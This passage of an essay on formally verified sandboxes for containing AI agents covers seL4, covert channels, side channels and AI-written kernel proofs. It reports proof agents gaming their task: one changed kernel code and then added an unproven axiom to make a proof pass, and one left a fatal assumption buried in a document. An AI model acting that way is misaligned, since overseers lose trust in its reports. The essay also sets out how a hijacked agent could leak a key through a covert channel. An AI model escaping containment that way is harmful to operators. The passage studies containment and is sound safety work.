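The operator could recover much of the loss without verifying the whole proxy. Giving each agent its own proxy would remove the path from A to B. The operator could also put a small, verified filter between the agent and the proxy. The filter would accept from the agent only the number of a package on an approved list, and return only files whose cryptographic fingerprints match those on the list. Even an attacker who controlled the proxy could not then deliver an altered package. Heiser reports that most components of LionsOS, an operating system built on seL4,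 have fewer than 500 lines of code, and that early work suggests automated tools can verify such components.

A covert channel would remain. With 1,024 approved packages, the choice of package carries log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information, so a hijacked agent could reveal a 256-bit key to whoever controls the proxy in 26 requests. Downloading every approved package in advance and disconnecting the proxy would close this channel, but the agent could no longer get anything new.

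### The case for provably safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, want to extend proof far beyond the sandbox. They argue that people should build powerful AI to provably meet specified requirements, and that no other approach can guarantee control. People may be unable to anticipate everything a superintelligent system would try, but even such a system cannot do what is mathematically impossible. AI could also find the proofs, which is the hard part. People would not have to trust that AI, because a short, simple program can check its proofs.

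*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) divides a safety guarantee into three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the AI meets the specification in that model, or at least puts an upper limit on the probability that it will not.

A verified sandbox fits this scheme well. Its world model need only describe a processor, memory and a few devices, whereas a requirement that an AI harm nobody would need a model of people and societies. Its specification can be as simple as forbidding one program from writing to another's memory. Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the physical world, and that the most worrying threats from AI are too complex to model. This objection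 is serious for the broader program but weaker for a kernel, because engineers design processors to follow a written description.

Even a sandbox's specification can be wrong. Klein and colleagues concede that a cynic could say their proof shows only that the code has "precisely the same bugs that the specification contains". They reply that the specification is easier to analyze because it uses simpler concepts and is a third of the size of the C code when both are written in the same notation. Proving integrity and confidentiality also catches some of the remaining specification errors. But an operator still has to decide which flows of information to permit.

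Hardware is a harder problem because an agent can attack it deliberately. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads certain parts of memory so often that nearby bits change, and Heiser acknowledges that no guarantee holds in that case. seL4's confidentiality proof covers information stored in the kernel but not information revealed by differences in timing. Researchers are working on timing, and meanwhile operators can share less hardware. *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels*, from AWS, describes limits on what AWS customers share. An operator with sensitive data could go further and give an agent a whole machine, though this costs more.

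The package proxy shows the third difficulty, which the verification community also recognizes. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), the keynote speaker Anjana Rajan warns that every component may behave as proven while the whole system remains unpredictable. Andronick, in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean*, cautions that inappropriate claims about seL4 could have serious consequences in real systems. Supporters can answer that a verified kernel at least limits which components must be trusted. In the proxy example, the operator needed to trust a small filter and a driver, not the entire proxy. But an agent with dozens of tools and cloud services could still depend on many trusted components.

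### How AI is changing the cost of proof

Dickson also doubted that AI would improve verification enough to help in time. That was a reasonable view in early 2026. In February, *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) described proof work on seL4 as still largely manual. In March, *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) gave two models a typical seL4 theorem, and neither produced a valid proof after about a minute of reasoning.

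By July, agents were doing much better on a different set of proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) describes an agent that could make up to 30 attempts at each theorem and use the proof checker's error messages to revise its work. Without human help, the agent proved every theorem the researchers selected from an expert-level library. Access to the checker may have mattered as much as a better model.

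Cost still looked like an obstacle. Also in July, *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimated that proving seL4's roughly 70,000 to 140,000 separate goals with an earlier agent would cost between $0.9 million and $1.8 million, at $12.60 per goal.

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) then used Claude Code agents to verify an entire existing kernel. They chose xv6, a small Unix-like teaching system that Kaashoek helped create, which has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The work took 102 days and produced about 1.6 million lines of proof. Two people working full-time for that long would have put in a little over half a person-year, compared with 11 person-years for the original seL4 proof. The work cost less than $3,000 in flat-rate subscriptions, plus rented cloud machines. Paying per token would probably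 have cost much more.

In some respects this proof goes further than seL4's. It covers eight processor cores, the boot code, a file system, and a disk that writes directly to memory, and it applies to the compiled kernel. But it does not yet show that secrets cannot leak from one process to another, or that the system will keep making progress. Kaashoek and Zeldovich trust their models of the processor, memory and devices, the proof checker, and a script that converts the kernel for the checker.

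The proof also covers a sandbox for unverified programs. A program inside it cannot corrupt the kernel, and it can change files only if it inherited access to them. But it can write to the screen, so it could display a fake command prompt. The theorem therefore does not cover what appears on the screen until the machine restarts. As with the package proxy, the guarantee does not extend to the channel that the operator left open.

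The verification uncovered 10 bugs in the kernel and one in a utility program. One of the kernel bugs could make the processor run leftover instructions from an earlier program after a new one had replaced it in memory. The official processor model on which the proof relied also contained an error. When the researchers ran 77 small tests on an emulator, a physical board and a simulated processor, they found 35 differences from their own model of the machine. Many were harmless, but one arose because they had wrongly assumed that disks carry out requests in order. The assumptions behind a proof therefore still need testing, even if the proof replaces much of the testing of the code.

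The agents needed supervision. One could not prove a claim about the file system because the kernel had a bug. It first changed the kernel's code to make the proof work, and later added the missing claim as an axiom, a statement accepted without proof. Automatic reports of the axioms exposed the second workaround. In another case, the theorem about recovery after a crash was worthless because it assumed that every restart began with a fresh disk. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document, but the researchers learned of it only when they asked whether the work was finished.

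A proof checker could not have caught that mistake, because the proof was valid. People still have to read the theorem, which here rests on 4,627 lines of definitions plus the processor model. That is much less than 1.6 million lines, but still a lot to get right. The researchers also had to design most of the abstractions themselves, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

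Making proofs easier to maintain may matter as much as making the first proof easier to write, since sandboxes need frequent updates. Adding a group of major features to the early seL4 took 1.5 to 2 person-years of new proof work. Kaashoek and Zeldovich updated their proof for 26 new versions of xv6, and an update typically took an agent 35 minutes. The comparison is rough because most of the xv6 changes were small, but a proof that takes minutes to repair need not delay an urgent fix.

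Larger programs will be much harder to verify. According to Heiser, the effort needed to verify a program grows with the square of its specification's size, although dividing the program into independent modules helps. Firecracker has about 13 times as many lines as xv6. If its specification were also about 13 times as large, verifying it would take more than 150 times the effort, and the result would still depend on KVM.
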